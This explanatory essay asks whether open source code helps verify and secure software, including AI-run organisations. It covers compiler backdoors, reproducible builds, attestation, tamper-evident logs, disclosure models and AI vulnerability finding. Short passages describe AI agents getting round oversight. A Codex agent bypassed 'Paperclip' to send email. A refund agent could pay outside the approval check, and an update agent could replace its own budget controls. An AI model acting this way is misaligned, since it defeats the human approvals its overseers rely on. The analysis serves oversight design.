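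Coleman also said that anyone could now see the same ranking code that X uses every day. Outsiders can't yet confirm this. In July Musk had promised to publish X's whole codebase after a security review, and The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reports that he also invited third parties to verify that it matches what runs on X's servers. There seems to be no public report of anyone doing so. Some companies don't claim a match. The scheduling firm Cal.com, for example, now keeps its production code separate from the code it publishes.

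### From source code to a running program

To verify a match, outsiders would have to do more than compare two folders of source code. Many programs go through a compiler, which translates what programmers write into instructions that a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how someone could use the compiler to hide a backdoor from anyone reading the source:

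1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's source looks innocent, but the trick is visible in the compiler's source.
2. Add another change, so that whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it puts both changes into that copy.
3. Translate the altered source once and install the resulting compiler. Then remove both changes from the source.

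All the source code is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the password to the login program. If anyone uses it to rebuild the compiler from clean source, it puts the tricks into the new compiler too. Thompson concluded that checking source code can't protect people from a program they have no other reason to trust.

David A. Wheeler later developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If compilation is repeatable and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result should be identical to what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. A hidden trick would normally cause a difference, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same one.

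Attackers have found easier ways to exploit the step that turns source code into a program. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders put a program on the company's build server that swapped in a malicious file during this step and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. Someone reading the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

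A reproducible build is meant to catch this kind of tampering. Normally, two people who build the same source get slightly different files, because details such as the time, the folder names or the order in which files were read affect the result. Developers can remove these differences so that everyone who uses the same source and tools gets an identical file. Builders can then compare fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. If several independent builders get the same fingerprint as the vendor, the vendor's file almost certainly came from that source.

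A matching build doesn't show that the source is safe, and all the builders may have used the same bad compiler. They also need to start from the right source. Part of the xz backdoor was only in the packaged releases, so people who built from those could have produced identical programs that all contained the backdoor. A match also doesn't show what a company has installed on its server, so it helps people who run the program themselves much more than people who deal with a company that runs it.

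### Proof from the machine

Remote attestation can supply some of the missing evidence about the server. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a processor and vouches for it with a certificate. When a program starts in a protected area of the machine, the hardware calculates the program's fingerprint. The customer sends a random number, which the hardware signs together with the fingerprint so that the operator can't replay an old answer. The customer then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one from the reproducible build.

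If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that a genuine processor loaded that program. The program may still have faults or read its settings from a database the fingerprint doesn't cover. The operator could also run a second server with different software and send some of the work there.

Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. A more serious limit is that the protection depends on the chip keeping its key secret from whoever owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing under $1,000 to watch the traffic between processor and memory, and extracted keys that would let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the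 machine, which an operator who wants to deceive customers may well have.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) applies attestation to AI-run organisations. The design has separate branches for setting the rules, doing the work and judging the results. Agents work inside attested areas, and the hardware signs the audit trail. The paper illustrates the scheme with a cross-border financial settlement, but only at the level of design. It has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from the NetX Foundation, whose own token would coordinate the proposed economy. The paper gives a reasonable account of what somebody could build, but it is weak evidence that the system would work or be affordable.

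Attesting the shop's server also doesn't cover the model if it runs on someone else's machines, as it usually does. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for checking the model that relies on mathematics rather than a chip's secret key. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's parameters, and then attaches a cryptographic proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check that the committed model produced that reply, without seeing the parameters.

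The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process) takes up nearly 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The article also reports that preparing the model takes 39 minutes, which covers about 16 million requests, and that making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary use of the model. This is still a large advance, since an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

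FlashProve is far from usable for agents. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and an agent may read more than that before it acts. It also requires a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same reply to the same input. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced in the ordinary way matched that version's preferred token at every position. A provider would have to change how it serves the model before customers could demand these proofs.

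Anthropic's team also does not guarantee that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and running code all describe the same system, so FlashProve has a smaller version of the problem it addresses. Checking a decision requires the prompt, so a shop would have to reveal its agent's instructions, and perhaps other people's data, to let a customer check even one.

### Logs that show tampering

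Attestation concerns which program is running, whereas a tamper-evident log helps to show whether someone has altered the record of what it did. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same code. The log calculates a code for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n)

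If someone alters entry 57, its code changes, and so does every code after it. But an operator that controls the whole log can recalculate them all. Signatures don't prevent this if the operator also holds the signing key. An outsider therefore has to save a recent code from time to time, or the operator has to publish one that it can't later withdraw. Anyone can then detect changes to entries from before that point.

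Even a perfect chain can't show whether its entries are accurate or complete. If an agent pays a refund of $840 but records it as $480, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. It also can't reveal an action that was never logged.

### The $500 refund

A hypothetical online lamp shop run by AI agents claims that a human approves every refund above $500. A customer who is owed a $640 refund wants to know whether to believe this, and the shop is unusually willing to help her find out.

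She starts with the public code. The part that sends refunds compares the amount with a limit and, if the refund is over the limit, checks for approval from an authorised account. This confirms that the software can enforce the rule. She also notices that the limit is a setting, that an operator can switch the check off, and that the code compares each refund separately, so two refunds of $320 on the same order would go through without approval.

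The shop then sends her its configuration. The check is on, the limit is $500, and one account, "j.ortiz", can approve refunds. This file is the shop's own account of how it has set up the software. The shop could have changed a setting just before sending the file, or could change one an hour later.

Next she builds the program from the public source and gets the same fingerprint as the vendor's release. This rules out a SolarWinds-style change to the release, as long as her own tools are sound, but she still doesn't know what the shop has installed. An attestation from the shop's server then gives the same fingerprint. If it also covers the configuration file, which many attestations wouldn't, she has good evidence that this server loaded the program she read, with the settings she saw.

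Finally, the shop lets her see the refund log for October, with other customers' names removed. It contains 31 refunds above $500, and each has an approval from "j.ortiz" before the payment. An outside accountant has saved a code from the hash chain every night, and the codes match, so the shop hasn't rewritten October's entries since the codes were saved.

The claim could still be false. The log identifies an account, not a person, so "j.ortiz" might be a script that approves everything or an agent using Ortiz's password. Approvals that always arrive two seconds after the request would be suspicious, but a script can be set to wait ten minutes. Even if Ortiz is a real person and gives the approvals himself, he may be reading only an agent's summaries and not the complaints.

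Some refunds may also bypass the server. If the agent's own program has a login for the shop's payment company, it can send money without going through the approval check, and the log won't show the payment. The Codex agent that sent a real email from its user's Gmail account got around Paperclip in much the same way. To find these payments, the customer would need the payment company's records, which the company would normally show to the shop or an investigator, but not to her.

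The shop could deal with part of this by having the payment company enforce the rule. If the payment company refused refunds above $500 without a second approval from a named person's security key, it wouldn't matter which program the agents used to request them. The customer would have to trust the payment company, which has less reason than the lamp shop to lie about the shop's refunds. This arrangement still wouldn't prevent Ortiz from leaving his key plugged into the server.

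## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

The customer who read the lamp shop's refund code could warn the shop that splitting a refund gets round the limit, but a dishonest customer could read the same code and ask for $640 in two halves. Whether publication makes the shop safer depends on which of them finds the fault first and how soon it is fixed. Most of the theory and much of the evidence comes from ciphers and ordinary software. It is relevant here because an orchestration layer is ordinary software, even if the agents it manages are not.

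### An enemy who knows the system

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it, and the third was that users should be able to change the keys easily. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that security must therefore depend only on the keys, and designers should assume everything else is public. More generally, any secret might leak, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. An operator can replace a stolen password in a minute, but if its security depends on hiding how an approval rule works, it has to write a new rule once somebody finds out.

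Kerckhoffs's principle is that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. People often cite it in favour of publishing code, but a designer can follow it and still keep the code secret. The principle is also about what a design should withstand, whereas many break-ins use mistakes that the designers didn't know they had made. Paperclip's company imports were vulnerable because its developers had missed a check, not because they were relying on secrecy. Under the principle, the lamp shop should assume that customers know the refund rule, and so add up all the refunds on an order, but this doesn't settle whether publishing code with unknown mistakes gets them repaired sooner or exploited sooner.

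### Anderson's equivalence argument

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued that publication makes no difference under ideal conditions.

He starts by observing that people who test a large program find the most obvious faults first and take longer to find each later one. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour of testing will reveal a failure is roughly K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. An attack is also a kind of test, so the same formula gives an attacker's chance of success.

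Suppose finding a fault takes four times as long without the source code (Anderson cites an estimate of three to five for mature systems). Testers spend 10,000 hours on an open program and another 10,000 on a closed copy of it:

- An attacker on the open program has a chance of K/10,000 per hour.
- The testers of the closed program worked without the source, so their 10,000 hours achieved only as much as 2,500. More faults remain, and an attacker who had the source would succeed at a rate of K/2,500 per hour.
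- But the attacker doesn't have the source either and needs four times as long, which brings the chance back to K/10,000.

One objection is that a closed program's own developers have the source. Anderson replies that a vendor may employ dozens of testers while tens of thousands of outsiders try out the product, so the outsiders soon do far more work than the insiders. That reply was reasonable when every insider needed a salary, but it is weaker now that a vendor can pay for a thousand AI readings of its own code.

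The argument also assumes that there are enough faults for statistics to work, that the faults are independent, that people find them at random and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson spends much of the paper on how these assumptions fail. For example, IBM used to fix a fault in its mainframe operating system only the eighth time somebody reported it, and many customers delay installing updates because an update can break a working system.

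Finding one fault can also lead people to related ones. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had an obscure design that few outsiders had examined in about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology lost most of its value. Secrecy had kept attackers away for a long time, along with people who might have found the problems while they were cheaper to fix.

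A large number of rare faults favours attackers. Anderson imagines a system with a million faults, each taking a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, so 1,000 hours of searching is typically enough. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 faults, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker will use. Anderson also mentions Eric Rescorla's conclusion that disclosing and fixing such faults might do net harm. So many faults remain that the patched program is hardly any safer, while unpatched copies become trivial to attack.

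### When attackers can try again

Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy counsellor in the Clinton administration, examined which conditions favour disclosure in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He gives the example of a pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom and leaves on top. It works well against the first trespasser, but if he survives, he can tell everyone where it is, and the pit is useless until the owner digs another one elsewhere. With software, anyone who has a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times on their own machine, at almost no cost, and share what they learn, so secrecy about how the program works tends not to last.

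He makes an exception for surveillance. A trespasser who walks past a hidden camera doesn't learn that it is there, so it still works the next time. By this reasoning, the lamp shop could publish its approval rule but keep secret which refund patterns prompt its accountant to check further. The patterns would stay secret only if the shop didn't reveal them by instantly blocking every suspicious request.

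In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire separately ranks how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. Advocates of open source usually have in mind the case where disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. In the typical military case, it helps attackers a lot and defenders very little. Swire calls the third case, where disclosure helps both a lot, information sharing. He calls the fourth the public domain, where disclosure adds little for either because the facts are already available.

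According to the summary, disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, when nobody can inform only the honest ones, and when nobody can order them to install a defence. All three conditions hold for people who host Paperclip themselves. But attackers read the same announcements, so a security notice from Paperclip belongs under information sharing, where disclosure could help either side more. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) praised Swire's article but noted that his model uses only rankings of "high" and "low", not numbers.

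### A race with numbers

A simple model with numbers treats the two searches as a race. Suppose a program has one particular flaw. Attackers find it at a rate of a per year, defenders find it at a rate of d per year, and after defenders find it the repair takes D years to reach users. The chance that attackers find it before users have the repair is

a/(a+d) + d/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−aD))

Here a/(a+d) is the chance that attackers find the flaw before defenders do. The rest of the formula is the chance that defenders find it first but attackers find it independently while users are still waiting for a fix.

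With a = 1 and d = 3, attackers would need a year on average and defenders four months. If the repair takes 30 days, the attackers' chance is about 31%. The table shows how publication might change that chance, using invented figures for how much faster each side becomes.

| Effect of publication | a | d | Chance with a 30-day delay | Chance with a 3-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code stays closed | 1 | 3 | 31% | 26% |
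| Both sides five times faster | 5 | 15 | 50% | 28% |
| Attackers twice as fast, defenders five times | 2 | 15 | 25% | 13% |
| Attackers five times as fast, defenders one and a half times | 5 | 4.5 | 69% | 55% |

If repairs were instant, making attackers and defenders both five times faster would change nothing, which is a small-scale example of Anderson's result. When repairs are delayed, the same change hurts users because attackers get five times as much done before the repair arrives. The repair would have to arrive in six days rather than 30 to leave users no worse off.

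The model assumes that the two searches are independent and memoryless, so someone who has searched for a year without success is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than someone who started today. It also assumes that every user gets the repair at the same moment, and it counts any discovery by an attacker as a loss, although some attackers never use what they find.

The independence assumption is probably the worst of these. If both sides run the same AI model over the same code, they may well find the same flaws within days of each other. A public patch also breaks the assumption, because it shows attackers where to look. Suppose the maintainers take 10 days to write the patch in private, and attackers need an average of 10 days after its release to turn it into an attack. With a = 1 and d = 3 as before, an owner who installs the patch a day after release faces a 34% chance that attackers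 can exploit the flaw first. The chance rises to 90% for an owner who waits 20 days.

A security update can reveal the flaw it fixes. Even in a closed product, an attacker can look for the flaw by comparing the program before and after the update. Open-source projects make this easier by showing exactly which lines changed, often with a note explaining why.

### What AI models find in source code

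Both searches are now much faster than in Anderson's day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model in spring 2026. Anthropic put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and gave the model an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." It assigned each copy of the model a different file to start with, beginning with the files most likely to contain flaws. The copy read the code, identified a possible flaw and ran the program to test for it. Another copy then checked whether the finding was real and important.

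One of the flaws was 27 years old and let a remote attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen other problems. With no human help after the initial request, the model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote a working attack that gave a stranger full control of a server.

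Until recently, writing attacks was much harder for AI models than finding flaws. In an experiment that gave models a set of flaws from the Firefox browser, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

The researchers work for the company that makes the model, and in April they couldn't publish details of most of the flaws because more than 99% had no patch yet. A later update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), includes some outside confirmation. By 22 May the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the high or critical ones. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. That is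 still a much better record than that of the AI-written reports that had flooded curl.

Maintainers couldn't keep up with the repairs. Anthropic had told them about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Openwall (2026) quotes the company's public tally for flaws of all severities, which was 97 known patches for 1,596 reports to 281 projects. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some unannounced patches, but some maintainers had also asked it to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched, so the true average is probably longer.

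The security firm Trail of Bits, which runs a similar effort for 70 codebases and often sends a proposed fix with its report, seems to have done better. Its public tally listed 466 accepted fixes for 2,036 reports of potential faults, or about 23%. Companies that use Anthropic's tools on their own code also moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. In the model's terms, AI has greatly raised d for popular open projects but has done much less to shorten D.

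### A head start for defenders

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public and gave it to about 50 partners, most of which build or maintain important software. OpenAI was finishing a similar model and planned to offer it only to a small group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its programme, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

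Restricting access gives defenders a head start. If they find a flaw at a rate of 15 a year and attackers can't begin for 60 days, defenders find it first more than nine times in ten. They also need to repair it within those 60 days, and judging by the figures from May, many would have missed that deadline. In the same update, Anthropic said that other companies would soon have equally capable models.

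A head start also helps only the organisations that get it, and those Anthropic chose for its scans maintain code that much of the internet relies on. A small team whose orchestration layer has 300 customers is unlikely to be chosen, though it can still use publicly available models. Even Opus 4.6, one such model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios.

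### From disclosure to attack

Attackers sometimes begin exploiting a flaw less than a day after it becomes public. Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents' workflows, with more than 145,000 stars on GitHub. On 17 March 2026, its developers disclosed a flaw that let anyone run commands on a Langflow server without signing in. The security company Sysdig was running honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers do. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the first attempt came within 20 hours of disclosure and that an attacker first stole data just under 25 hours after it. Because the servers were decoys, these results can't show how many real companies lost data.

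According to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the attackers built their tools from the description in the security advisory. If so, a closed product with an equally detailed advisory might have been attacked just as quickly. Carlini and colleagues, who call a patch "a roadmap to the bug", also gave the model Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those.

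AI agents may also make it harder to prepare a patch quietly. Maintainers often agree on an embargo, a period in which they keep a flaw secret while they write the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes now protect users less because agents can turn small public clues into working attacks. He wants projects to write and release patches faster.

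Some older evidence indicates that attackers make better use of disclosed flaws when the code is open. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College compared attacks on open and closed software using two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems. In his 2010 paper, quoted by LinuxInsider, he found that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open software, started sooner, reached more of their targets and made more attempts. In *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, he suggests that attackers learn from the source code how a weakness works.

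The security researcher Dave Aitel, writing as dave (2010) on the Dailydave mailing list, objected that one widely exploited WordPress flaw could skew the whole result. He also thought Microsoft's habit of releasing many patches on the same day distorted the comparison. Ransbotham's data also starts from already disclosed flaws, so it can't show how many flaws outside readers had helped to remove earlier. It is relevant to the wait for a repair but provides little evidence about who finds flaws first. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that the manner of disclosure had a similar effect, with attacks spreading sooner and further after full public disclosure than after limited disclosure.

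People who host their own software often take weeks to install a patch. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws in their systems that were on an official list of flaws under active attack. That figure covers all kinds of software, and there seem to be no public figures for Paperclip or similar products. If Paperclip's users patch at a similar pace, many would still be exposed long after the first attacks.

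Automatic updates would shorten the wait, but they let the vendor, or anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems, change the program on every customer's server. An AI-run company could instead have an agent watch for new releases and install them. That agent could then replace the software that enforces its own budget and approvals, so a cautious operator would want a human, or at least a separate system, to confirm each update.

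### Reading programs without the source

If AI models can read compiled programs as easily as source code, keeping the source private no longer slows attackers down, and publishing it gives them little extra help. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux and runs the open-source company CIQ, comes close to this view in an article for FOSS Force. He describes how Mark Russinovich of Microsoft gave an AI model a program that Russinovich had published as raw machine code in a magazine in 1986. The model worked out what the program did, wrote explanations for it and found a subtle bug. Kurtzer concludes that secrecy offers less and less protection. He adds that customers of closed products will learn about flaws they cannot fix themselves.

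A short program for the Apple II is weak evidence about a modern business system. Kurtzer says models are better at getting the gist of a compiled program than at fully reconstructing a complex one, and that doing this on the scale of a whole Linux distribution is still some way off. His company also benefits if customers decide they need access to source code.

The tests by Carlini and colleagues are stronger evidence. The team gave Mythos Preview closed-source programs from which the developers had removed the names and labels that help people read code. The model reconstructed plausible source code, searched it for flaws, then checked possible flaws against the original program. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave the team full control of smartphones. None had a patch at the time, so the team published no details. The team also gave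 no costs or success rates for this work, so we can't tell how much the missing source code slowed the search.

Anderson's argument and the race model both depend on that ratio. Researchers could measure it by having the same AI model search the same program on the same budget, with and without the source code. Until then, it seems fair to say that secrecy gives much less protection than it used to for any program that attackers can download. It never gave many business tools much protection, because programs written in languages such as Python or JavaScript often reach customers as readable text, or something close to it.

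A hosted service is different because outsiders don't have the program. They can send it requests and study the replies, and an AI model can do this tirelessly, but they have no compiled file from which to reconstruct the code. The vendor can also watch the attempts, slow them down and close suspicious accounts. Outsiders may still obtain some of the code, such as the part that runs in a customer's browser, any open-source components and anything a former employee takes with them. But the approval rules and permission checks normally run on the vendor's server, so Kurtzer's argument doesn't apply to them, and keeping that code private probably still slows attackers down considerably.

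The vendor of a hosted service can also repair every customer's copy at once, so the table's three-day column applies. If publication made both sides five times faster, the attackers' chance would rise only from 26% to 28%. But a vendor that already runs strong AI models over its own code may gain little from outside readers while attackers gain a lot, and in that case the attackers' chance rises to 55% (the table's last row). A hosted vendor should therefore mainly consider what outsiders would find that its own searches miss, whereas for self-hosted software the speed of patching matters at least as much.

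### The DAO

In 2016 The DAO, an organisation with public code, lost a large part of its money through a kind of flaw that people had already warned about. It was a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organisation governed by a smart contract, a program that usually runs on a blockchain and enforces the rules between members. Humans voted on what to fund and no AI was involved, but code held the money and paid it out. The DAO launched on the Ethereum blockchain in April and raised about $150 million worth of the currency ether within weeks.

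Members who disagreed with the majority could leave and take their share into a new "child" DAO. The contract did this in the wrong order:

1. It moved the member's share of the ether into the child DAO.
2. It sent a reward payment to the member's address.
3. It set the member's balance to zero.

If the address belonged to another program, the payment in step 2 started that program. The program could then send another request to leave before the contract reached step 3. The recorded balance would still be the old one, so the contract would move the same share again, and this could repeat many times.

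On 9 June the programmer Peter Vessenes publicly described this kind of flaw. On 12 June the company behind The DAO's code acknowledged the problem but said no funds were at risk. Five days later an attacker used the flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a child DAO.

Public code had helped defenders identify the type of mistake before the attack, but they couldn't install a repair in time. Nobody could edit the contract once it was running, and moving the money to a corrected one required a proposal with at least two weeks of debate. A conventional firm could have switched off its server on the first evening. The DAO's designers had deliberately given no one that power, because members were supposed to trust the code rather than a manager.

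Measures outside the faulty code saved most of the money. The rules locked the stolen ether in a child DAO for about four weeks, so the attacker couldn't spend it immediately. Volunteers used the same flaw to take most of the remaining ether before another attacker could. In July, most of the people running Ethereum adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which members could reclaim it. A minority objected to changing the outcome and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

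Smart contracts could also provide better evidence on whether source code helps attackers. Anyone can download the compiled form of every contract on Ethereum, but only some developers publish the source, so comparing contracts with and without published source could show what the source adds. There doesn't seem to be a good study of this. A study would have to account for how much money each contract holds, because contracts holding a lot tend to have published source, which depositors want to see, and also attract more thieves. Anderson suggested following a program that has split into an open and a closed version to see which becomes reliable faster, which would avoid some of this difficulty.

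## Were Cal.com and NHS England right to close their code?

In spring 2026, two organisations decided that AI had made it too risky to keep their code public. Cal.com, which sells appointment-scheduling software, announced on 14 April that it was closing the code behind its live service. About two weeks later NHS England, which leads England's public health service, reportedly told its teams to make their repositories private. Both acted on the theory that public code now helps attackers more than defenders. Neither organisation's code runs an AI organisation, but both had live services and personal data to protect.

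### Cal.com

In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Bailey Pumfleet argues that finding flaws used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can use an AI model to search public code for them. He compares open code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He also complains that the new AI security products each find different flaws, so Cal.com can't get a reliable account of how secure its software is.

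As an example, he cites a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel" and says AI produced working attacks for it within hours. He seems to have merged two of Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview, the old OpenBSD flaw and the working attack on FreeBSD. This hardly affects his argument, since both systems are open source. More importantly, he describes no attack on Cal.com that began with its public code, and doesn't estimate how much longer attackers will need without it.

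Pumfleet's complaint about security products is also evidence of how many flaws remain. If several good tools search the same program and their lists barely overlap, most of its flaws are probably still undiscovered, by the same reasoning as with the fish in the lake. Some of the disagreement may just be false alarms, or tools that look for different things. A company in that position has good reason to fear an attacker with one more tool, and also to want help from outsiders who use tools it hasn't tried.

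Cal.com released an open version, Cal.diy, under the MIT licence. Pumfleet says the production code has "significantly diverged" from it, with major rewrites of how the service handles logins and data. Sourav Rudra's It's FOSS article, *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"*, says Cal.diy lacks team and organisation accounts, single sign-on, automated workflows and the analytics dashboard. Cal.diy's documentation recommends it only for personal, non-production use and directs businesses to the paid product. Rudra wonders whether AI was the real cause of the closure or "the perfect scapegoat".

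The missing features are mostly ones that businesses pay for. This fits a commercial motive, but it also fits Pumfleet's security explanation, because a company worried about attackers would want to hide the code that guards its business customers' data. Pumfleet hopes Cal.com can return to open source one day but sets no condition for it. A condition would have made his explanation easier to believe, because people could later have checked whether the company kept its word.

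The divergence does strengthen the security case in one respect, because people who copied the old repository don't have the rewritten login and data-handling code. Cal.com also hosts its own service, and private code still slows attackers down most in hosted services. For customers of that service the decision was defensible, although Cal.com offered little evidence for it.

People who host their own copies were left worse off. Attackers can still read the code those people run, but Cal.com doesn't officially support Cal.diy and leaves its upkeep to volunteers. A small business that relied on the open version now has to pay Cal.com, maintain the software itself or use Cal.diy despite its warning against business use.

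### What NHS England closed

Most of what outsiders know about NHS England's decision comes from Terence Eden, who was head of open technology at NHSX, a former health service technology unit. In May, he published a guidance note called SDLC-8 in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*. NHS England had sent out the note on 29 April, and several people had leaked it to him. Neowin's *Is this the end?* and other coverage relied on his copy.

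The note required all repositories to be private by default. A team could keep one public only if it had an "explicit and exceptional need" and an Engineering Board approved. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption, and on 11 May NHS England would switch a group of repositories labelled "P&P" to private. The note named Mythos as an example of AI that can read and reason about code on a large scale. It presented the closure as a precaution while NHS England assessed the risk.

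Accounts differ on why NHS England closed its code. Kimmich and John (2026) state in *Open by Default After AI* that it acted after receiving reports of flaws through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Eden guessed at a similar cause. A comment under his post quotes a December 2025 Digital Health News article in which a source said NHS England had already removed its open-source policies. The source cited security concerns and a lack of capacity to maintain the software. If that is right, NHS England began moving away from open source months before Mythos, and limited maintenance capacity may have mattered as much as AI.

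The number of closed repositories is also uncertain. Eden (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, put it at nearly 200 in mid-May. Kimmich and John found reports ranging from nearly 200 to over 850 as of 17 May, and said closure was only partial.

By 23 November NHS England had not reversed the policy. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reports that at least 152 more repositories had disappeared from four NHS-related organisations since the start of September. About a third of those organisations' repositories had gone since May. The count covers repositories no longer at their old public addresses, so it may include a few that teams moved or removed for ordinary reasons. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for governments to publish the code they pay for.

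### The objections

Eden's most practical objection was that NHS England had acted too late. People had already copied the code, and he had helped to back up every NHS repository. The code's licence allows anyone to republish it. In August, Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) described a similar archive of repositories withdrawn from across the UK government. The archive contained a lot of web code, statistical scripts and some climate research, and the writer found no state secrets.

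This also supports Eden's claim that most NHS repositories contain nothing that could realistically cause a security incident. His examples are data sets, guidance, internal tools and page designs. Making those private stops other public bodies from reusing them and gives patients almost no extra protection.

Eden also says that AI tools are "just as effective against closed-source", but Anthropic's tests on closed programs don't support a claim that strong, especially for hosted services. In *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), the FSFE makes the narrower point that attackers can still examine live systems and the components they depend on, while independent experts can no longer inspect the code and report problems. Both critics have a stake in the dispute. Eden helped write the policies that NHS England was abandoning, and admits he is bitter about it.

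On 14 May the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets technology standards for the UK government, responded with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The guidance doesn't name NHS England, but it rejects the policy in SDLC-8. GDS accepts that publishing code helps attackers somewhat, and that AI may help them more. But it argues that this is usually much less dangerous than the flaws themselves and slow repairs, so government code should stay open by default.

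A team that wants an exception has to write a short threat model explaining who might attack, what the published code would add to their capabilities and how the attack would cause harm. The exception should be narrow and expire unless somebody approves it again. Even without an exception, some details should stay out of public repositories, such as the addresses of administrators' pages and the thresholds that trigger security controls.

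GDS also requires every team to have, among other things, a named owner, a monitored address for reports of flaws, automatic checks for passwords in the code, and agreed deadlines for repairs before it publishes the code of a public-facing system. A team that can't manage this is supposed to get more staff or retire the system. Making the code private doesn't count as a solution, because the weak system would still be running.

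The guidance bases its judgement about risk on "user research" and gives no measurements, so its claim that source code helps attackers only modestly is a reasonable opinion, not a finding. It also warns that closing code can become permanent, because developers stop writing for outside readers once a repository is private, and reopening it then takes more work. The position in November is consistent with that warning. Kimmich and John, who favour open code, point out that GDS can't easily make NHS England comply.

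### A password in public for 18 months

In November, the security company ControlPlane gave both sides new evidence. Kobie (2026) reports in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that its researcher Chris Nesbitt-Smith scanned 349 codebases from 33 UK public bodies and found problems in about two-thirds of them. He worked on a laptop, using versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet models that are available to any customer. More than 100 of the flaws were serious, according to Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED magazine. Nesbitt-Smith said a routine security review would have caught many of them.

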